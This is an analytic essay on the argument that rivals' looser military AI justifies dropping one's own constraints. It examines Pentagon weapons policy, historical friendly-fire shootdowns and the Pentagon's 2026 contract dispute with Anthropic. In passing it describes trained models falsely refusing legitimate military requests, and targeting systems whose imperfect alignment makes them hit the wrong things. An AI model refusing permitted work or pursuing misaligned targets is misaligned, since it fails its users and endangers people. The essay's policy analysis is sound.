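# The argument that adversaries require less constrained AI

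## What the argument claims and which constraints it targets

The adversary argument is the claim that a rival's lack of constraints on artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason to remove one's own. A constraint here means any deliberate limit on what an AI system does or what people may use it for, or any rule about how they must test it before use. Officials, companies and commentators have made the argument about weapons that choose their own targets, military use of commercial chatbots, and safety laws for the companies that build the most capable models. The rival is usually China, though some official documents do not name one.

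The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, nearly states the argument in one sentence. In the memo, dated 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that in such a race "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

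Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and legitimate users intend. Hegseth did not define the word. *Off Target* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, noted this and used the definition in the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office, where alignment measures whether a model's behaviour and outputs represent human preferences or values. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quoted Hegseth's sentence with an added explanation, "between humans and AI". Semafor reported that AI safety advocates, including some at the AI company Anthropic, worried that the wording glossed over guardrails.

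On any of these readings, imperfect alignment is partly a danger to the side that owns the system. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things and gets better at hitting them as its capabilities improve. So Hegseth was accepting a risk to his own side as well as to other people. Commanders make the same trade with all sorts of equipment when they choose between using it now with its faults and fighting without it until a better version is ready. That is a reasonable thing for a defence secretary to weigh, but his sentence does not include the facts needed to judge whether he weighed it correctly.

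One of the missing facts is what the rival does. President Trump supplied a version of it five months later in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that competitors were using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." Together, the two documents contain most of the adversary argument, but the rest has to be filled in.

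### The five premises

Take any constraint and call it C. For a rival's conduct to justify dropping C, five things have to be true:

1. The rival lacks C.
2. C costs one's own side capability or speed.
3. That cost affects who prevails.
4. C cannot be narrowed, compensated for or made reciprocal.
5. Removing C is less dangerous than keeping it.

The argument is good when five premises hold: an enemy fields drones that attack without waiting for an operator, the operator's delay loses engagements on one's own side, those engagements decide the war, no partial measure closes the gap, and the mistakes that drones make on their own do less harm than defeat would. Under those conditions, requiring an operator would be hard to justify. The dispute is over how often all five premises are true at once.

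If any one of these premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. If the rival has the same constraint, or something that works like it, the rival's conduct is no reason to drop it. The constraint may still be a bad one, but its critics need an objection that would hold if the rival did not exist. If the constraint causes no disadvantage, for example because engineers run the required test while the crews are still in training, dropping it gains nothing.

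A constraint can also slow deployment without changing who wins a war. Hegseth's memo, which used the slogan "Speed wins", left out this possibility when it ordered his department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A safety review that extended this to 60 days would slow deployment, but whether it would lose anyone a war presumably depends on whether the model drafts personnel reports or helps to steer interceptors.

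Premise 4 is easy to overlook because talk of "removing" a constraint obscures the alternatives. One is to narrow it, as American weapons policy does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials. It exempts some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed craft, the exemption covers attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department thus addressed a real problem of speed through an exemption while keeping the review for other weapons. The other alternatives are to compensate for C by making up the loss elsewhere, with more interceptors or computing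 power, or to make C reciprocal by getting the rival to accept it too.

The last premise weighs the danger of losing to the rival if C is kept against the danger of bringing back whatever C was there to prevent if it is removed. The second danger tends to be left out. CNAS recalls that in 2003 American Patriot air-defence systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members, and that incidents of this sort drove decades of investment in testing. Anyone arguing for less testing has to take the risk of such deaths into account.

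All five premises must hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. A constraint that greatly reduces speed, for example, is also more likely to affect who wins. A defender can reasonably reply that defeat would be bad enough to justify acting on a one-in-three chance, but the same reasoning then applies to a small chance of catastrophic malfunction under premise 5. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) splits the related case for deregulating AI into three premises, which must likewise all hold.

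### Five kinds of constraint

None of this can be tested until someone specifies C, and the word "guardrails" covers at least five different things.

A refusal is a model's trained behaviour of declining a request it classifies as unsafe or forbidden, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb. Developers train this behaviour into the model itself, so it remains in any software a customer builds on the model, whatever the contract allows. If the person asking about bombs teaches bomb disposal to army engineers, declining is a false refusal, because the request is legitimate for that user.

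A use limit is a term in a supplier's contract or policy that forbids certain uses of its model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 concerned, among other things, the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In the January memo, the Department of War had already called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and given its acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such language lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits from the supplier.

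Human-control rules govern what people must decide, supervise or be able to stop when a weapon uses force. They rest on the definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can break off the attack, and calls such a weapon operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad.

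Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, NATO uses the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states argued in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

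Such a rule can constrain even a weapon that is technically able to operate without it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find targets, track them and carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. The company's design and the users' procedures thus keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

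The same directive separately requires testing and review before use. Unless the weapon is exempt, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or requests new instructions.

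Hegseth's January memo orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to testing, certification and other processes, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth did not specify whether this means finishing tests sooner or running fewer of them. He called barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "operational risks" in a speech, according to an account published by Air University, an Air Force institution. Delays do create a risk, because soldiers face the enemy without the tool they are waiting for, but the phrase applies equally to a tool that reaches them with undiscovered faults.

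The remaining constraints apply to model developers, whoever their customers are, and include laws, executive orders and companies' own safety policies. For example, President Biden's executive order on AI imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies until President Trump rescinded it on taking office. Arbel and Tokson collect cases in which politicians and lobbyists cited the race with China to oppose such rules, including the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

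### Why evidence about one kind does not carry over to another

Governments already treat these constraints separately. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The same paragraph requires "rigorous" testing and says every system must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor it and take corrective action. Defense One reported in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) that Hegseth's January memo similarly left out any mention of ethical use but did not explicitly rescind the department's preference for human control over weapons.

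Each constraint also needs its own evidence. If a Chinese chatbot answered questions about explosives that an American one refuses, that would support premise 1 for refusals on that subject, but it would not be evidence of whether the Chinese army lets drones choose their targets or whether an American drone needs an operator. The drone may not contain a chatbot. Israel's Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters by itself, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, as Just Security points out, and the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive in 2012. Both came long before companies were training chatbots to refuse.

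Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator. If the report is right, it is evidence about Russia's rules on human control, but not about how Russia tests its weapons or what Russian law requires of AI developers.

Even refusals and use limits, which both concern commercial models, need separate evidence. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" contract gives up its contractual objections, but the model it delivers may still refuse requests because nobody has retrained it. A model that refuses nothing may also come with a contract that forbids much of what the customer wants to do. A general who complains that "the AI won't do it" could be describing either problem, and the remedies differ.

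| Constraint | Who can lift it | What would show its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, by retraining, or a customer able to modify the model | False refusals on real military tasks; test scores with and without the safety training |
| Use limits | Supplier and customer, by agreement | Missions that a contract term in fact blocked |
| Human-control rules | The government that fields the weapon | Speed and results of engagements with and without an operator |
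| Testing and review | The defence ministry, or the legislature where statute requires the test | Months added before fielding, set against the faults found |
| Laws and company policies on developers | Legislatures, governments or the company | Delayed releases and the expense of compliance |

### Three claims that are easy to confuse with it

The adversary argument often appears in the company of three other claims, all of them more modest and to my-side-must-win readers just as attractive.

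Calls for the military to adopt AI faster can leave safety constraints alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues for faster adoption, but the obstacle it criticises is organisational. The Pentagon had moved its AI office out of the top leadership and into the research and development arm, which risked telling the forces that AI was not ready for use. Much of Hegseth's memo is also about faster adoption. He ordered units to open up their data, buy computing power and hire technical staff more quickly, none of which requires changing tests or human-control rules. CNAS calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate, and then argues that trust will replace capability as the main limit on what the military can do with AI, so the advantage will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on." On that view, alignment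 work helps the military adopt AI faster.

Another claim, which is hard to deny, is that the military needs models trained for its own work. Developers have mostly trained commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS observes that national security work routinely conflicts with each of these aims, since it involves withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. The White House allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own where security or the mission requires it. But customisation would replace civilian refusals with military ones, not eliminate refusals. For example, an army would want a model to refuse very dependably to reveal secrets to users without the right clearance. CNAS considers alignment harder for such work than for civilian use, since the model must deceive or keep secrets when authorised and never otherwise.

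The claim that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should set the limits leaves open how strict those limits should be. A legislature may write tighter rules than the companies had. In 2026 a US Senate panel approved a defence bill that would regulate autonomous weapons while largely supporting the Pentagon's wider use of generative AI, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Those two positions are consistent, though it was uncertain at the time whether the full Congress would pass the bill.

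An official could want new models in soldiers' hands within 30 days, want them trained on military work, and think that Congress, not Anthropic, should write the limits. She could consistently also insist that an operator choose each target and that senior officials sign off before an autonomous weapon enters service. Persuading her to drop either requirement would take evidence that the rival does without it, that it puts her side at enough of a disadvantage to decide the outcome, that no exemption or agreement would solve the problem, and that the delay it causes is more dangerous than the weapon would be without it.

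## Autonomous weapons and the argument from speed

The military version of the adversary argument is usually about speed. A machine can detect a target and fire before a person has understood what is on the screen, so a rival whose weapons fire on their own will tend to shoot before a military whose weapons need an operator's approval. On this view, requiring human control is a disadvantage that grows as weapons get faster.

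Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, made the best-known version of the argument. At a CNAS forum in December 2015, he suggested that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would move towards fully automated warfare, as Soviet planners had hoped to do. At a Washington Post event in March 2016, he said that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. But he said the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen too fast for people to react, such as cyberattacks and electronic warfare.

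Work later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that people could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks without help from AI. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. It defended these weapons only on condition that they were properly designed and tested and that a human commander or operator authorised their use.

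That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a person can authorise force well before a weapon fires. Officials judge a weapon when they approve its design, perhaps years before it is used. A commander judges the situation when she switches the weapon on and sets where and for how long it may attack. An operator may also judge each target seconds before the shot. A fast enemy reduces the time for the operator's decision but affects the other two much less.

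### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and most of it concerns decisions made before a weapon is used. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it sets no minimum time for that judgment. The department left "appropriate" undefined again when it revised the directive in 2023, which Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised. Their criticism is fair, since such a loose standard is hard to enforce. But the same looseness makes the directive a poor example of a rule that slows soldiers down in combat.

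Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for mobile radar trucks and attacks any it finds. The drone is autonomous because nobody picks the individual truck, and the exemptions for protecting bases and vehicles do not cover it because it is not defending either. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the Army must therefore submit it to three senior officials for review before formal development. They check whether the drone can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, whether its design and planned use account for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and whether the Army has good plans for testing it against an enemy who fights back. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

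At the second review, before fielding, the officials check that testers have tried the drone in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. Operators need training, a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Army must then keep monitoring the drone and get new approval for any substantial change to its algorithms, targets or the places where it operates. A version that attacks only trucks an operator has selected doesn't need the senior review, but it still needs the testing and a legal review.

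The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The department had thus already written much of Hegseth's trade between delay and imperfection into its rules.

In the 2012 version, the deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

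The directive does not amount to a ban, though Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Defense Department, that it forbids developing certain kinds of weapon. A defence official added to the confusion in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), maintaining that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That is inconsistent with the directive, which explains how to get approval for weapons that attack without one. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

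An engineer who wrongly believes that the rules forbid a weapon may never propose it, which would delay its development. Explaining the rules would fix this without removing any of them.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how long the senior review takes or whether it has stopped any weapons, dangerous or useful. According to a Congressional Research Service report quoted in Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found officials repeatedly unwilling to discuss specific weapons. Claims that the review has slowed the United States or prevented accidents are therefore guesses.

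### The 2023 revision and the update ordered in 2026

An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change." According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added a flow chart and a working group that turned an amorphous review process into a procedure staff could follow, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. It also widened the exemption for defensive weapons. The 2012 exemption covered weapons defending crewed ships, aircraft and bases. The 2023 version added weapons that protect a base from another location and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

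In June 2026 the White House ordered another update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the memorandum described the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, which leaves it largely unclear whether the rules should become looser or tighter. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies if it compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. His office's list of his questions included how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision at the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

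The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. If officials have finished the update, its changes are not publicly known.

The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

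Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mostly about building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange". *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise presented the command as an answer to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. A pilot can control an uncrewed drone throughout its flight, so the command could buy many drones without changing who decides to fire. But it will give the military a senior officer with a strong interest in keeping reviews short.

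### A drone swarm attacks a sleeping base

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Under Secretary Emil Michael, has offered two cases in which waiting for a person would be absurd. He says he put both to Anthropic while negotiating the limits on its model Claude. In the first, which he described to Pirate Wires (2026), hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI-guided laser could shoot them down. In the second, there are 90 seconds to stop an incoming hypersonic missile.

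Anthropic disputes Michael's account of its answers. In the Pirate Wires version, the company granted an exception for the swarm but wanted a phone call each time for cases like the missile. Anthropic called this "patently false", Semafor reported. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had offered exceptions for both. By August, his account again included the phone call, with a thousand sleeping soldiers on the base and two minutes to respond to the missile, according to a transcript posted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* by the blogger CDR Salamander (2026). Michael says that 20 people in the room heard the exchange. The hypotheticals need an answer regardless of whose account of the meeting is correct.

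Defence against drone swarms is a good case for autonomy. Suppose 300 drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour first appear on radar five kilometres from a base. They arrive in two minutes, which leaves 0.4 seconds per drone. An operator who had to approve every shot would lose most of the base.

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has waived senior review for autonomous weapons used in local defence against saturation attacks, provided that an operator supervises them. The exemption covers a laser that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, and one soldier on night watch can supervise it. The Army would still have to test the laser, review its legality and record why the exemption applies.

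If everyone is asleep, including the watch, nobody is supervising the laser and the exemption does not cover it. The Army would then have to get senior approval long before the attack, get a waiver, or keep one person awake to supervise.

The operator may not be the bottleneck. If the laser has to stay on each drone for three seconds, it destroys only 40 of the 300 in two minutes even with no human delay. The base needs more lasers, and slow purchasing can leave it undefended regardless of the rule on autonomy. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance that aimed to reform the department's approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described as historically lengthy.

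### A hypersonic missile with two minutes to impact

A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 135 kilometres in 90 seconds. Michael is thinking of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would put some interceptors in orbit. No person could steer an interceptor by hand in that time, so he is right that computers have to do the tracking and aiming. They might also have to tell warheads from decoys.

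The directive is less clear here than for the swarm. A missile is equipment, the attack is time-critical, and since 2023 the exemption has covered interceptors away from the base they protect. A supervised interceptor defending an American base in Guam would therefore probably qualify. But the exemption is for "local defense" of installations with personnel, or of vehicles and vessels. A shield in orbit that protects a whole country is hard to describe as local, so it would probably need senior review.

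Officials would finish that review before the shield entered service, so it would not use up any of the 90 seconds. Michael defends the shield by arguing that autonomy carries little risk in space because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." This is a sensible argument to put to the reviewers. They would presumably ask how the shield distinguishes an attack from a satellite launch or a missile test, since shooting down a Chinese rocket by mistake could start the war the shield is meant to deter.

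| Weapon | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Laser defending a staffed base from drones, operator on watch | Exempt from senior review |
| The same laser with nobody supervising | Senior review or waiver |
| Supervised interceptor protecting a staffed base from missiles | Probably exempt |
| Orbital shield protecting a whole country | Probably senior review |
| Drone that picks out and attacks people by itself | Senior review or waiver |

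Neither of Michael's cases involves or supports a decision to attack a person. A missile can be recognised by its speed and course, and it cannot surrender. A man in a field may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and telling these apart depends much more on judgement than on reaction time. He also moves slowly, though infantry do sometimes act in seconds, for instance when they fire an anti-tank missile. Even then, a tank can defend itself by shooting down the missile without choosing to kill the crew that launched it.

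Speed also does not correct a bad target list. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that AI caused the error, but a weapon that worked through the same list faster would have struck the school sooner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

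The distinction between attacking missiles and attacking people depends on the weapon identifying its targets correctly. In both of the US Army's Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the battery had misidentified the aircraft as a missile. Patriot is about as close as real combat has come to Michael's second hypothetical, since it is designed to hit fast missiles on short warning and can do so automatically.

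On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected an object approaching and classified it as an anti-radar missile. The object was a British Tornado returning to base. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery was operating without its links to headquarters, where staff might have recognised the plane. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry found fault with the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

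The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery picked up what looked like a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

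In the first case a person approved the machine's mistake, and in the second people removed the only safeguard without intending to attack. Having a human somewhere in the process was not sufficient in either case, so an official's promise that there will always be one is not enough reassurance on its own.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that came within its reach, and the task force judged it a substantial success against them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same war, and with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate weapon can be dangerous. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have misidentified about four flights. Counting the nine real missiles,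 almost a third of the targets it classified as missiles would have been aircraft with people aboard.

The task force recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, links that let batteries share what they detect, and more operator control over the system's major actions, with the displays and training to make that possible. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootdowns, argued years later that training was still the weak point. He warned that crews who mostly watch a machine work lose the skill they need when it goes wrong.

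Machine speed was valuable against nine missiles, but deferring to the machine by habit led to the deaths of three allied airmen. The Army kept automatic engagement available and put more work into deciding when to use it. In the terms of the adversary argument, it found ways to narrow and compensate even though the enemy's missiles were still fast.

### The Vincennes and the Stark

People make terrible mistakes under time pressure even without autonomous weapons. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship, but the aircraft was an Airbus climbing on its way to Dubai.

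The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, and one of them had linked it to a military identification code that did not belong to it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed the error largely to stress and to sailors unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than twice Michael's 90 seconds but still too short for a crew who had already made up their minds. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

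Supporters of autonomy can fairly cite the Vincennes, where the crew made a mistake that the computer did not. Work argued in 2021 that there was a moral imperative at least to explore whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes. But the case does not show what Aegis would have done by itself. People set the criteria for its automatic mode in advance, and whether an airliner flying towards a warship in a gunfight would have met them depends on who wrote them and which threats they feared.

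Investigators recommended closer coordination with civilian air traffic and changes to the displays, which had made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. None of these measures involved making the ship fire faster. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

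Rogers had reason to fear waiting, however. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a gun that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles. The crew had left it on standby, so it had no chance to stop the missiles, though it might have failed even if switched on. The attack is probably the best historical case for the argument from speed. It supports an automatic last-ditch defence against missiles, supervised by a crew that can turn it off, and the directive exempts that kind of weapon from senior review.

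### What autonomy adds in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supplies a different argument for autonomy, based more on radio links than on reaction times. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most of these drones need a continuous connection to an operator. If jamming, hills or distance break it, the drone drifts off course or crashes.

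Drones hit their targets far more often when software can finish the attack without the link. In an earlier CSIS report, from 2025, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That reduces the number of drones a unit needs for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. These estimates come from a war zone rather than a controlled trial, but even if they are much too high, commanders are unlikely to give up the gain.

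In the usual arrangement, a pilot chooses the target and software guides the drone over the last stretch after the signal is lost. The US Department of Defense directive classes this as semi-autonomous, because the software only homes in on a target that an operator selected, and exempts it from senior review. The 2012 version excluded from this exemption any uncrewed craft that would look for a new target after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version has a similar effect, because it requires senior review for any weapon with an intended autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies.

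Operators can also keep control of drones despite jamming. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic control cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable limits range and can snag or break, so it is only a partial solution.

CSIS makes a stronger case for going further. A typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. If software did some of this work, an army could fly many more drones with the same number of soldiers. CSIS also argues that Russia learns from every engagement in which it uses its V2U drone, and that the United States cannot match that rate of learning "by deliberating". An army could fall behind in this learning even if its operators made every firing decision in time.

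CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia has got. It describes the V2U as fully autonomous, and later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Yet it also says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, and find and strike its own target, and that Russia has only come closest. The functions it calls routine in Ukraine are narrower, such as recognising targets and helping with navigation. On that evidence, the large gains so far have come from autonomy that leaves the choice of target to a person. Neither army has shown publicly whether a drone that chooses its own targets hits more of the right ones, or how many wrong ones it hits.

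CSIS wants the United States to catch up without dropping the directive. It proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to many drones at once, and starting to experiment with autonomy in U.S. exercises, where mistakes do less harm. These trials could show how much less effective drones are under heavy jamming when an operator has to choose the target. If the loss was too great in a real war, a commander who needed drones that find and attack targets on their own could ask for senior approval, or for a waiver if there was no time.

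## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

Directive 3000.09 leaves the final decision on an autonomous weapon to Pentagon officials. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier could add limits of its own, and by October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to file the emails and memos behind its decisions.

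### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on the government's highly restricted classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

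Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The terms allowed analysts to use Claude to study foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited anyone from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

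That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for all three million Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Hegseth's memo of 9 January extended the demand to every supplier by ordering "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts. The memo calls military AI a race from its first paragraph, but the paragraph with this order mentions no rival. The only reason it gives is that suppliers' policies may get in the way of lawful military work. The order appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", next to a ban on models with ideological "tuning".

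From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged polite emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When the emails became public at the end of June, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded that the dispute had really been about who decides how the military uses AI, not about access to Claude.

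Both sides were harsher in public than in private. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth said his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

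He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The government had never used the designation against an American company in this way, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

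The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael sent Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In a memo dated 2 March, he had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

### Which reasons depend on a rival

Of the Pentagon's reasons, only competition with China fits the adversary argument. In podcast remarks reported by SecurityWeek, Michael treated Anthropic's limits as an obstacle to giving drones and other machines more autonomy, which the military wanted in order to compete with rivals such as China. A language model might be used in Agent Network, one of the seven flagship projects in Hegseth's memo. The project is supposed to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If Chinese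 commanders let software run those steps while American commanders waited for a person at each one, the Americans could lose engagements.

That is a good reason to want such a system but a weaker reason to need it from Anthropic, since Hegseth said he had other suppliers. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Limits on those uses would therefore hinder it little, at least for now. The Pentagon's best reply is that plans change in a war, and that it should not have to renegotiate a contract during one.

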